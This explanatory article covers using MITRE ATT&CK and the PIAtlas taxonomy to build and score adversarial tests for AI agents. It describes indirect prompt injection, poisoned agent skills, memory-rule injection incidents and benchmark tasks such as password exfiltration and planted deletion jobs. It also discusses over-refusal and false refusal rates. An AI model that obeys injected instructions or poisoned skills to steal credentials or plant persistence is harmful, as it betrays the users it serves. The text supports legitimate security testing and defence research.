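# MITRE ATT&amp;CK as a taxonomy for generating and evaluating adversarial inputs to AI agents

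## MITRE ATT&amp;CK and the ways an AI agent receives hostile input

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers break into computer systems and what they do once inside. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it and lets anyone use it for free. Security teams use it to plan exercises and to work out which attacks their monitoring would detect. More recently, researchers who test AI agents (programs in which a language model operates software on someone's behalf) have used its categories to decide which hostile inputs to write, to derive many test cases from a few hand-written ones, and to report which kinds of attack succeed.

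ATT&CK lists actions on machines, so it does not obviously apply to a language model, whose input is text. It applies only because an agent can turn text into actions.

### What MITRE built the catalogue for

ATT&CK began as an aid to testing. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to FMX, a research environment in a monitored part of MITRE's corporate network. One team played an intruder who was assumed to be already inside, and another tried to detect it. Both teams needed the same list of intruder behaviours, the first to write scenarios and the second to measure its progress. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It later added macOS, Linux and cloud services, along with separate catalogues for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

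ATT&CK entries are based mainly on what real attackers have done. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main source is public threat intelligence and incident reporting; MITRE also includes published research on new techniques that are similar to common attacker behaviour, since attackers tend to adopt them quickly. According to Strom and colleagues, relying on real incidents keeps out attacks that are possible in theory but too difficult or too useless for attackers to try.

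ATT&CK can only be as complete as the reporting behind it. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, although MITRE does consider information contributors can share about them. The catalogue also leans towards the well-resourced, persistent groups that analysts track by name. It is therefore a good record of known behaviour but a poor basis for estimating how often each behaviour occurs.

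ATT&CK's level of detail is deliberate too. Models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divide an attack into a few broad phases, which are too coarse to tell a defender what to look for. Databases of software flaws and malware samples list many specific items but contain little about why an attacker would use one. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between the two because it describes individual actions and their purposes. They add that it is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software, which MITRE covers in other catalogues.

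### From tactic to procedure

ATT&CK has four levels. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, and a technique is a general way of achieving it. Some techniques divide into sub-techniques, which are narrower forms of the same behaviour. A procedure is a specific way an attacker has carried out a technique or sub-technique.

MITRE currently lists 15 tactics for Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud services.

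| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| Resource Development | Set up resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and pass for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
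| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Steal data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

The table looks like a sequence, but MITRE treats the tactics as unordered, and a single intrusion need not include all of them.

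MITRE's Persistence category, for example, covers the techniques attackers use to keep access to a machine after a restart or password change. One of these is Scheduled Task/Job (T1053). Every major operating system can run programs at set times, and an attacker can use this to start malicious code repeatedly. *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), last revised in May 2026, covers Windows, macOS and Linux, as well as containers, network devices and ESXi, a system for hosting virtual machines.

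The sub-technique Scheduled Task, T1053.005, is one level down and covers only the Windows Task Scheduler. Its page, MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), lists well over a hundred procedure examples, each tied to a named group, campaign or piece of malware. The group APT33 created a task that ran a script several times a day. APT-C-36 disguised its tasks as Google's. During the 2022 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, the Sandworm Team used scheduled tasks to run data-wiping software at a chosen time. The NotPetya malware scheduled a restart for one hour after infection.

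These last two cases have little to do with keeping a foothold. A technique can serve different aims, so Strom and colleagues describe tactics as tags and allow a technique to carry several. A sub-technique has exactly one parent technique but need not share all of its parent's tactics. For instance, only some forms of Scheduled Task/Job help an attacker gain higher permissions. Adding up the techniques under each tactic therefore counts some of them more than once.

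A single procedure can also fall under several ATT&CK entries. In MITRE's standard example, an attacker uses PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, to insert code into a running process and read credentials out of its memory. This procedure falls under three entries. Real attacks often span several entries in this way, so giving each test only one label is a simplification.

### The current version

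MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year. The current major version, v20, was released on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise section has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The figures of 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, which still circulate, are correct for v19, released on 28 April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates* for v19, 2026). MITRE brought the number of tactics to 15 in v19 by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

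| Part of ATT&CK | v19: tactics / techniques / sub-techniques | v20: tactics / techniques / sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 15 / 222 / 475 | 15 / 227 / 479 |
| Mobile | 12 / 77 / 47 | 12 / 78 / 47 |
| Industrial control systems | 12 / 79 / 18 | 12 / 78 / 26 |

MITRE has since issued v20.1. As MITRE's *Version History* explains, a change after the decimal point normally means corrections and no new content.

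The October release also added more AI-related content to ATT&CK itself. MITRE mentions new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in Enterprise and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a commercial study aid, reports nine additions, including AI prompt injection. That number matches the net growth in the Enterprise counts.

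### How text becomes an action

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it for a program that creates a malicious scheduled task, it can at worst write the program, and a person still has to run it.

An agent removes that person. It consists of a language model and software that gives the model tools for tasks such as reading and writing files, fetching web pages, sending messages or running commands in a shell, the text interface through which a user controls an operating system. The software sends the model the user's request and a description of the tools. The model replies with a request to use one, for example to open a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Some agents pause for a person's approval before risky steps, but many run for long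 stretches without it.

An agent's commands run with whatever permissions the agent has, so an agent that can create scheduled tasks for legitimate purposes can also create malicious ones. The model also receives, as a single text input, the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the contents of every file and web page the agent has opened. Developers mark these parts and train models to give some of them more authority than others, but following the marking is a learned tendency that an attacker can try to overcome.

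ATT&CK becomes useful once an agent can act on a machine, because the agent can then do the same harm that MITRE has catalogued from human intruders, and a tester can look for it in the same places. For example, if a hostile input leads an agent to install a recurring job, the tester can check the test machine for that job, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

### Three routes for a hostile input

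An adversarial input is text or a file meant to make an agent act harmfully. It can reach the agent by several routes, and the right response depends a good deal on the route.

In the simplest case, the user is the attacker. Someone with access to the agent asks it to set up a hidden recurring job on somebody else's machine, and the agent should refuse. Such a request is hard to tell from ordinary work because administrators schedule tasks every day. Strom and colleagues make a similar point about detection, noting that many catalogued behaviours are also routine. Their example is a standard command for checking a computer's network settings, which attackers and support staff both run. An ATT&CK label is therefore not enough to determine whether a request is harmful.

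In indirect prompt injection, an attacker outside the conversation plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a project's documentation, where an attacker has planted an instruction to schedule a job. The user is a victim and has asked for nothing wrong, so the agent should finish the summary and ignore the planted instruction. Refusing the whole task would also be a failure, though a milder one than following the instruction.

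The rule that an agent should treat what it reads as information and never as orders does not work for a poisoned agent skill. An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a kind of task, such as preparing a spreadsheet or deploying a website. The agent loads it in order to follow its instructions, so an attacker who writes or alters a skill can put a harmful step among legitimate ones, where it looks like part of the job, or inside a script that the agent runs without reading closely. Like a compromised software library, the skill may also stay installed, so that one deception affects every later task that uses it.

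All three routes can lead to the same scheduled task, and so to the same ATT&CK entry. A useful test description therefore has to record three things separately: the action the test aims at (the payload), the channel the input arrives through (the delivery), and how the text is written to make the model comply (the construction).

Other lists deal more directly with AI. ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is also organized by tactics and techniques, and it includes attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its training data. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. Prompt injection is first on the language-model list. Both lists are written for developers and, unlike ATT&CK, do not break an intrusion down into individual actions.

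### The steps of a test suite

A test suite built on ATT&CK generates inputs from these categories and scores the agent's behaviour numerically. Studies differ in the details, and some skip a step, but the usual order is as follows.

1. Choose the categories. The researchers pick tactics or techniques from a particular version of ATT&CK and drop those that the agent has no means of carrying out. An agent without a shell may have no way to schedule a task.
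2. Write the seeds. A seed is a starting test case, usually hand-written. For Scheduled Task/Job it might be a skill or a document that tries to make the agent create a harmless marker job on a disposable machine.
3. Mutate them. A mutation is a rule or a model prompt that turns one test case into another, and the new case is a variant. A mutation may change the wording, the disguise or the file that carries the instruction.
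4. Check the variants. Some will no longer work, and others will have drifted into asking for something that belongs in a different category.
5. Run the agent on each case in an isolated environment. Several runs are better than one, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.
6. Score the results. The researchers can inspect the machine for the new job or use a judge model, a language model that classifies what the tested agent did. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or scenarios that meet the study's definition of success, and the definition matters: an agent that tried to create the job and failed counts as a success in one study and not in another.
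7. Count the coverage, meaning the share of a stated list of categories that the suite tests, or alternatively the share in which an attack succeeds. The two figures can be far apart. Either way a single scheduled-task case may be enough to mark T1053 as covered, although attackers have many ways of scheduling a task. Strom and colleagues saw the same trouble on the defenders' side: they thought it unrealistic to expect coverage of every technique, or even of every procedure within one, and wanted anyone who claims coverage to be able to explain which procedures they mean.

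## What an ATT&amp;CK label says about a test input

An ATT&CK label on a test input usually identifies the payload, but not how the input is constructed or delivered. Two tests with the same label can therefore share no text and arrive through different channels.

This follows from what MITRE catalogues. A human intruder types commands directly, so most entries don't need to cover how an attacker got the machine to run them. A few exceptions do, such as the entries under Initial Access and the new one for AI prompt injection that Rees reports. A test with only one of these labels would have the opposite gap, since the label identifies how the attacker got in but not what the attacker wanted done.

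### Six tests under one label

Suppose a tester stores a fake password in a settings file on a disposable machine. The payload is to open that file and copy the password into a second file, where the tester can look for it. In ATT&CK, stealing passwords belongs to the tactic Credential Access. A technique label would be narrower and would distinguish a password in a file from one in a running program's memory. Testers can't always be certain that the label is right, and even a correct label doesn't describe the text that the agent read.

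The tester writes the payload as a bare command and as the same command with a claim that the IT department needs the password for an audit. The tester puts each version in an email, a web page and a skill file.

| Delivery | What the user asked for | Bare command | Command with a claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A summary of the inbox | Test 1 | Test 2 |
| Web page | An answer from the page | Test 3 | Test 4 |
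| Skill file | A website, deployed with the skill | Test 5 | Test 6 |

All six are Credential Access tests. If one agent copies the password only in tests 5 and 6, and another only in tests 2 and 4, both have an attack success rate of 33% for Credential Access, but they need different fixes. The operator of the first agent should vet skills before installing them. That would not help the second agent, which copies the password when an email or web page falsely claims authority. Both agents would pass a suite containing only test 1.

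### PIAtlas and its six classes

A tester can list an agent's delivery channels fairly easily. Listing the ways to construct an injection is harder because the possible wordings are practically unlimited. In the survey paper *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that a model vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) allows about 10^250 different 50-token texts. To address this, they developed PIAtlas, a taxonomy published in October 2026 that sorts prompt injections by construction alone.

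Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data the agent reads, such as documents and tool outputs. The attacker adds a text x to u (direct injection) or to d (indirect injection) and looks for the x most likely to produce the response the attacker wants. They separate the action the attacker wants, which they call the request, from how x is delivered and how it is built. They use "payload" for the words that state the request. Their definition of delivery includes the channel, the medium (text, image or sound), any visual trick that hides the text from people, and whether the attack is spread over several turns. They also set aside the search method, meaning whether a person or an optimizing program found the text.

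To derive the classes, they hold the request fixed and ask which other parts of the text an attacker can change to make the model comply. They describe what a model does with an instruction as six decisions and assign one class to each. They call this a simplified account of behaviour that makes no claim about the model's architecture.

| Class | Decision that the attack exploits | Why it can work | Techniques |
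|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Is this an instruction, and does it outrank the others? | Models learn to follow instructions and separate them poorly from data | 7 |
| Structural spoofing | Where does the text come from? | Models learn to trust the format of a conversation, which an attacker can imitate | 5 |
| Obfuscation | What does the text say? | Filters and safety training mostly cover plain text, but models can read encoded, translated and reworded text too | 8 |
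| Social engineering | Is there a reason to comply? | Models pick up a susceptibility to social pressure from human writing, and training makes them helpful | 7 |
| Scenario framing | In what situation or role is the request made? | Safe behaviour depends partly on the assistant role, and models are good at playing others | 4 |
| Output coercion | What form should the response take? | A model tends to continue a response in the form in which it began | 3 |

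The 34 techniques divide further into 131 sub-techniques. In the password example, the bare command is only instruction manipulation, while the version that invokes the IT department is also social engineering. If the tester had formatted the text to look like a system message, the second class would have been structural spoofing instead, because a claim of authority counts as social engineering when made in prose and as structural spoofing when made through tags or formatting.

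Each label applies to a stretch of text, so one attack can have several labels. Annotators decode any disguised text first, because they cannot check for the other classes until they can read it, and they assign instruction manipulation last.

### What the PIAtlas corpus shows about benchmarks

Alongside the taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis released PICorpus, a collection of attack instructions from 20 public datasets. Removing exact duplicates reduced it from 868,374 records to 444,498. About 94% of these come from three public hacking games or competitions, and most attempts in such contests fail. In the two competitions with success labels, about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded.

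Only 8,663 records have PIAtlas labels, and all of them are templates, meaning attack texts with the payload removed. Of these, 4,663 come from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. The corpus includes four instructions from the one dataset on agent skills, but none of them are labelled. The findings are therefore a poor guide to tests 5 and 6 of the password example.

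A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels. The first author then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers. Agreement was high for classes, at 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no missing or extra labels. It was 0.92 for techniques, but the model and the author chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56% of the records. The class-level findings are therefore more reliable than the technique-level ones. Only one person labelled the records, so it is unknown how closely two people would agree.

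Most benchmark attacks combine classes. The median template has two, and 77% have one or two. Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of templates, while obfuscation, the rarest class, appears in 5%.

Damianakis and Psounis also examined four benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents, and found that each covers only two to four of the six classes. They count a class as covered if it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates.

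| Benchmark | Labelled templates | Classes exercised |
|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing |
| InjecAgent | 105 | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing |
| AgentDojo | 36 | The same two, plus social engineering and obfuscation |
| AgentDyn | 11 | The same two, plus social engineering and obfuscation |

Even a count of four classes overstates coverage, because obfuscation is included for AgentDojo based on three templates and for AgentDyn based on only one. ASB is more than fifty times the size of AgentDojo but covers half as many classes, because its 2,000 templates are five wordings combined with 400 tool names. None of the four benchmarks has a template with scenario framing, so doing well on one of them doesn't show whether a defence works against attacks that invent a fictional situation.

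The LLMail-Inject attackers used a different mix of techniques from the benchmarks. Structural spoofing appears in 76% of their sampled templates, against 35% in the benchmarks, obfuscation in 69% against 5%, and social engineering in 67% against 29%. Scenario framing was less common, at 4% against 14%. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that people who can observe a defence turn to constructions that benchmarks neglect. That is plausible, but it rests on one competition against one set of defences, and the sample over-represents attempts that got the assistant to call its email function. The results are good evidence that a fixed benchmark can miss what attackers do, but weaker evidence about which classes attackers of other systems would choose.

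### What ATT&CK, ATLAS, OWASP and PIAtlas classify

Damianakis and Psounis also reviewed 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets for prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce content that it was trained to refuse), and compared all 1,488 of their categories with the PIAtlas classes. They found that 779 correspond to at least one class. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal, how the attack is delivered or its stage. The 44 sources include ATLAS but not ATT&CK.

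They examined the techniques in the August 2026 release of ATLAS that concern language models, retrieval and agents, and found that most fall outside PIAtlas. They class LLM Prompt Injection, including its direct, indirect and triggered forms, as delivery, and the poisoning of an agent's tools as a mixture of delivery and lifecycle. They class extracting a system prompt and exfiltrating data through an agent's tools as goals. Only three named techniques describe construction: LLM Prompt Obfuscation, False RAG Entry Injection (a forged document inside the material that a model retrieves) and Delay Execution of LLM Instructions. The description in the ATLAS entry for LLM Jailbreak also lists construction strategies, such as role play and overriding instructions, but they don't have their own identifiers.

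The prompt injection entry in OWASP's 2026 list, LLM01:2026, describes an attack by its delivery surface, how it spreads and how it is encoded. In Damianakis and Psounis's reading, the entry covers how an attack is constructed only through the encoding and a few of the examples.

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Payload | Delivery | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | An attacker's action and its purpose | Yes | In a few entries | Hardly at all |
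| ATLAS | A step in an attack on an AI system | In some entries, such as credential harvesting | In many entries, including prompt injection itself | In three techniques and one list of strategies |
| OWASP LLM01:2026 | The risk of prompt injection | As a list of possible outcomes | Yes | Encoding and a few examples |
| PIAtlas | A feature of the attack text | No | No | Yes |

A tester could label the payload with ATT&CK, the delivery with ATLAS or OWASP, and the construction with PIAtlas. None of them alone would distinguish all six password tests. ATT&CK puts the tests in one group and PIAtlas puts them in two, while the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection fits the email and web-page tests regardless of their wording.

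### One axis or a grid

The argument for giving construction its own axis is that an attacker can change an attack's topic and channel and reuse the rest. When products gain a new channel, such as long-term memory, a list organized by channel needs a new category, even though the attacks using that channel may be built in familiar ways. Lists that mix these axes also have overlapping categories. An email containing an encoded command to steal data could count as indirect injection, obfuscation or data theft, so totals from two such lists are hard to compare.

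A grid that classifies each test on several axes also grows quickly. The example's 15 Enterprise tactics, six PIAtlas classes and three deliveries make 270 cells. Replacing the tactics and classes with ATT&CK's 227 techniques and PIAtlas's 34 makes 23,154, not counting combinations of techniques, which most attacks use. PIAtlas's six classes alone are few enough to test one by one, and AutoPI, an automated attacker, uses PIAtlas to guide its search.

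Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, make the case for a grid. They point out that the attack text alone may not show whether there is an attack. A line in a document that tells the reader to send a report to some address should have no effect if the user has asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate order if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They therefore classify the injected text together with the user's task and the system, on nine dimensions with two values each:

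- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attack comes in one piece or several
- whether the user can see it
- whether a reader can understand it without decoding
- whether it waits for a condition
- whether it tries to change the agent's memory or settings
- whether it concerns the topic of the user's task
- whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content
- whether it lets the user's task succeed

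That gives 2^9 = 512 combinations, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each. They included a dimension only if it makes a difference to defences. One of their six real cases shows why combinations matter. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein contained instructions that led the assistant to store a malicious rule in its memory. A defence that limits what text from untrusted sources can cause may stop an ordinary injection from a document, but a stored rule can come back in a later conversation as trusted text. A suite that tests untrusted sources and memory changes only separately could miss this.

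The size of the grid is less of an obstacle if a suite aims to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Nine two-way dimensions have 144 such pairs, and six well-chosen tests are enough to include them all. Yet the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined together miss 13% of the pairs, or about 19. Covering every pair is also a low bar, since six tests would leave 506 of the 512 full combinations untried.

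Their grid also records little about how the text is constructed. It covers whether someone has to decode the text, but not whether the text uses commands, flattery or a false claim to come from the IT department. If the six password tests match in other respects, the grid separates them only into the four in untrusted emails and web pages and the two in a skill that the system trusts. Tests 1 and 2 get identical labels on all nine dimensions.

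Real incidents suggest that recording construction alone would be a mistake. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed attacks from 2024 to 2026. All 13 used instruction manipulation, none needed more than three classes, and in many the clever part was the delivery. In an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, for instance, the text was a plain command hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. Damianakis and Psounis accept that PIAtlas does not show where most of an attacker's effort goes, and they keep delivery as a separate field in PICorpus.

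A test description should record the user's task and the system's trust rules as well as payload, delivery and construction. Researchers can then report each one separately and test combinations of those that are likely to interact, such as trust and memory. They will still need written rules for where one category ends and another begins. In one of the six cases Chang and colleagues describe, an attacker used invisible characters to hide instructions in a legitimate skill. Their label for this is hidden but directly interpretable, which makes it a matter of presentation. Under PIAtlas's rules, invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation, which is part of construction.

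### How complete the six classes are

Neither approach can guarantee that its categories include every kind of attack. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier taxonomy of single-prompt attacks, notes that automated tools that work through a matrix of attack styles and harms are limited to the styles and harms that someone supplies. Damianakis and Psounis call the coverage of their six classes "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee" and say that other numbers of classes are possible. For example, they think it would still make sense to merge social engineering with scenario framing.

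Their main evidence is that none of the 1,488 earlier categories required a seventh class. This is weaker than it sounds, because the same two people designed the classes and placed the categories. They could also put a category outside the taxonomy, as they did with 48% of them. The earlier taxonomies may also share blind spots.

The labelled attacks cannot settle the matter either, because the model chose from a fixed list of techniques and labelled any injection that met no other test as instruction manipulation. An attack that worked in an entirely new way would also have received that label, which 99% of the templates have, so someone would have to read the templates to notice it.

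Damianakis and Psounis ran a further check that did not depend on choosing labels. They converted the 4,663 benchmark templates into numerical representations, using a model instructed to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic, and had a program group similar ones. The groups matched the PIAtlas labels moderately well, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by benchmark alone scored 0.40. In a coarser grouping into ten clusters, two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques fell in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for pairs picked at random. Much of the grouping therefore reflected the style of each benchmark. The result supports the idea that a template's construction can be detected in its text, but it does not show that there are six kinds of construction.

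PIAtlas also covers only attacks with readable instructions, so a distorted image that misleads a model without containing any words is out of scope. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, must not fit as a technique of an existing class, must recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and must require a different kind of defence. The third condition keeps the list stable but delays additions. A new kind of attack seen only once or twice would not yet qualify, so a test suite could cover all six classes without testing for it.

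## Writing test cases from ATT&amp;CK techniques

An ATT&CK entry describes a behaviour in general terms, so a tester has to turn it into a specific request before an agent can act on it. Some testers write short fragments and have a program combine them, which produces prompts for every category with little effort. Others write each task by hand, along with a check of whether the agent carried it out. Meta built its CyberSecEval benchmark from fragments in 2023, while AdvCLI, a later benchmark, uses handwritten tasks.

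### CyberSecEval's sentence fragments

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark with two parts, only one of which uses ATT&CK. That part measures how often a language model helps with a cyberattack when asked, and the other measures how often it writes insecure code.

Meta's security engineers filled a spreadsheet with three kinds of sentence fragment. Lead-ups give the asker's supposed role, such as a researcher or a security analyst. Contexts set the form of the request, such as a request for code or for a harmless example. Behaviours come from ATT&CK, such as scanning a network for open services. A program generated every combination of the three, and Meta's Llama-70b-chat then rewrote the resulting sentences to make them more complex and varied. This produced 100 prompts in each of ten categories, or 1,000 in all.

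The method takes little writing because each fragment is reused in many prompts. For a category with five lead-ups, five contexts and four behaviours, an engineer would write 14 fragments and get 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 prompts, but these would cover only four behaviours. A model that refuses one prompt about a behaviour will probably refuse many of the other 24, so the results carry less information than 100 unrelated tests would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of prompts, m is how many share a behaviour, and ρ is the correlation between their results. With n = 100, m = 25 and ρ = 0.3, the prompts are equivalent to about 12 unrelated tests.

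Combining fragments also multiplies mistakes, because every prompt built from a mislabeled fragment would carry the wrong label. For example, one of the sample fragments that Bhatt and colleagues list under Execution is about crawling websites for information on an organization, which would normally fall under Reconnaissance in ATT&CK. They also describe the prompts as covering all of ATT&CK's categories, but they use ten categories, and Enterprise had 14 tactics at the time.

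To score a model, Bhatt and colleagues collected three answers to each prompt. A program first looked for typical wordings of a refusal. If it found none, Llama-70b-chat wrote out what the answer could mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b judged whether the answer would help an attacker. The researchers checked this procedure by reading 465 answers themselves. Of the answers it labeled helpful to an attacker, 94% were helpful, and it caught 84% of all the helpful answers. At those rates, the number of answers it labels helpful is about 0.84 / 0.94 = 89% of the true number, so its totals are slightly too low.

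They tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average the models complied with 52% of the requests according to one passage, and 53% according to another. The Code Llama models complied more often than the general Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the code models were better able to do what the prompts asked, and may have had less safety training. The models refused most often when a prompt concerned evasion or execution, and helped more with discovery and reconnaissance, where a request could easily have an innocent purpose. (One of the paper's summary points states the opposite.)

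The models had no tools and answered a single message, and the judge models read any code in the answer without running it. A prompt labelled Persistence therefore tested whether a model would write something useful about keeping a foothold, but not whether an agent would set one up. Bhatt and colleagues also did not assess whether the answers could be combined into a complete attack.

The scores also reward refusing too much. A model that refused every security request would get a perfect score but be useless to administrators, who have legitimate reasons to make many of the same requests. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) kept the ATT&CK prompts and added harmless requests that look suspicious. They call the share of these that a model refuses its false refusal rate, and read it alongside the rate of compliance with attacks. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding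 the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, still used 1,000 of the ATT&CK prompts, from the benchmark's third version, and found that six small open models in their original form complied with between 59.0% and 98.1% of them.

### Prompts that are too obviously malicious

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, made the most direct criticism of the prompts in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025). They argue that attackers who use a chat assistant ask it small technical questions and have no reason to say what the answers are for. They wrote 100 such questions by hand, based on common ATT&CK techniques, each in two forms, an "intent" that reveals the attacker's purpose and a neutral "prompt" that leaves it out. In one case, the intent is a request for help debugging code that includes the name of a technique for getting a harmful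 file past web filters. The neutral prompt is the same code with only a question about why it fails to save its output.

They put both forms to three models, along with a sample of 100 ATT&CK prompts from CyberSecEval 2. They ran everything five times.

| Model | Complied with CyberSecEval sample | Complied with stated intent | Complied with neutral prompt | Answered neutral prompt correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
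| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Compliance was lower still, at 8% to 34%, on 40 hacking requests from HarmBench, a general collection of harmful prompts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that commonly used prompts are "too obviously malicious to models", so refusal rates on them are weak evidence of how a model would treat a careful attacker.

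This is a good criticism of how people read CyberSecEval scores, but the gap between the first and third columns is only partly due to wording, because the two sets of prompts also differ in subject and level of detail. Comparing stated intents with neutral prompts is more informative because the subject stays the same. The neutral prompts still add technical details, such as the operating system or programming language, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda compare the two forms only on compliance, not accuracy.

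Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that some of their questions are not inherently malicious and that refusing them would often be an overreaction, so the 99% compliance rate on neutral prompts is also not a failure rate. Their question set measures how much an assistant helps someone who hides a bad purpose, while CyberSecEval measures whether a model refuses when the purpose is fairly plain. A developer might want to know both, but should not expect a model to do well on both by refusing more.

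Their version took more work per question and covered less. Their count of prompts by tactic shows none for Resource Development, Initial Access or Lateral Movement, and has no entry for Exfiltration or Impact. They left out techniques that make little sense outside a particular attack, and techniques for which a program could not grade the answer. Where they could, they graded by running the model's script in an isolated environment. For other questions, a program checked the answer for expected words, a method that can mark an unusual but correct answer as wrong. They describe the results as preliminary because the question set is so small.

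Running a script is a step towards testing actions, but a test case for an agent also needs a machine to act on and a way to see what changed.

### How AdvCLI turns techniques into tasks

AdvCLI, first published as AdvCUA in October 2025 and revised in 2026, is a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Every task comes from a malicious user, so the benchmark does not test indirect prompt injection or poisoned skills.

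The developers started with the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix and kept only techniques that an agent could carry out on Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux, without attacking a web application. The agents also had to work in Docker containers, which are isolated environments that share one operating system kernel. These containers cannot restart or load kernel modules, and they lack systemd, the standard Linux service manager, so the developers removed techniques that depend on any of these. This left 77 techniques under ten tactics, with none from Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Discovery or Impact.

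Three researchers with PhD-level experience in security and AI agents then went through the remaining techniques. They worked from a written guideline and independently recorded the following for each candidate:

- its main tactic and ATT&CK identifier
- whether it could work on the test system
- which machine the agent would attack, and with what permissions it would start
- whether the task needed a deliberately weakened setting
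- what should change on the machine if the attack worked
- how a program could check for that change

The experts had to agree that the mapping was right and the task feasible. They also rejected tasks that needed outside systems, produced only harmful text, or would not give the same result after a reset. For the tasks they kept, they wrote a malicious goal, combined it with one or more techniques, built the check and tested it, revising as they went.

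The result is 140 tasks of three types. In 40 direct requests, the user asks for a harmful result without giving a method. In 74 technique-based tasks, the user also describes an attacker's method for achieving it. The other 26 are multi-stage chains, in which the agent must complete several steps of an intrusion.

The agents work in a small imitation of a company network, with a workstation, an administration server and a web server. This is more realistic than a single machine, but the designers made some things easy. Passwords are weak, and the standard instructions for several agents include a way to log in to the administration server with full permissions. Those instructions also tell the agent to carry out the user's operations without asking questions. This may raise the success rates, because an agent that would normally ask why someone wants a system directory deleted has been told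 not to.

### Trigger, probe and verify

AdvCLI checks whether an attack succeeded with fixed programs that inspect the machines, rather than with a model that judges the agent's transcript and can mistake a confident report for a completed attack. The programs run three kinds of check, and a task can combine them.

A trigger creates the condition that activates a planted mechanism. Many attacks do nothing at first, so a tester who checked immediately would find no damage. For example, one technique-based task is to put a program on the administration server that deletes a system directory after receiving a particular network signal. The trigger sends that signal from outside the agent's session, so any later deletion comes from the planted program and not from the agent.

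In this example, a probe in a separate session then checks whether the directory is gone. For a direct request to delete the directory, the probe is enough on its own.

Verify is a check run inside the agent's original session. It can find evidence that a probe from another window would miss, such as the current working directory, temporary files or settings that disappear when the session closes.

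These checks are repeatable and do not depend on what the agent claims, but each tests only for the effect its writer expected. A check may fail an agent that reaches the same goal in an unexpected way, or miss other serious damage the agent causes.

AdvCLI labels the deletion example as Defense Evasion, Persistence and Command and Control because the signalling technique serves all three tactics in ATT&CK. But the probe checks whether a directory was deleted, and destroying data belongs to Impact, which is not among AdvCLI's ten tactics. The task therefore counts towards three tactics that describe how the attack waits and starts, but none that describes the damage. A reader who sees a success rate for Persistence would not guess that some of those successes were deletions. Recording the technique and the checked effect as separate fields would avoid this.

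### What the agents did

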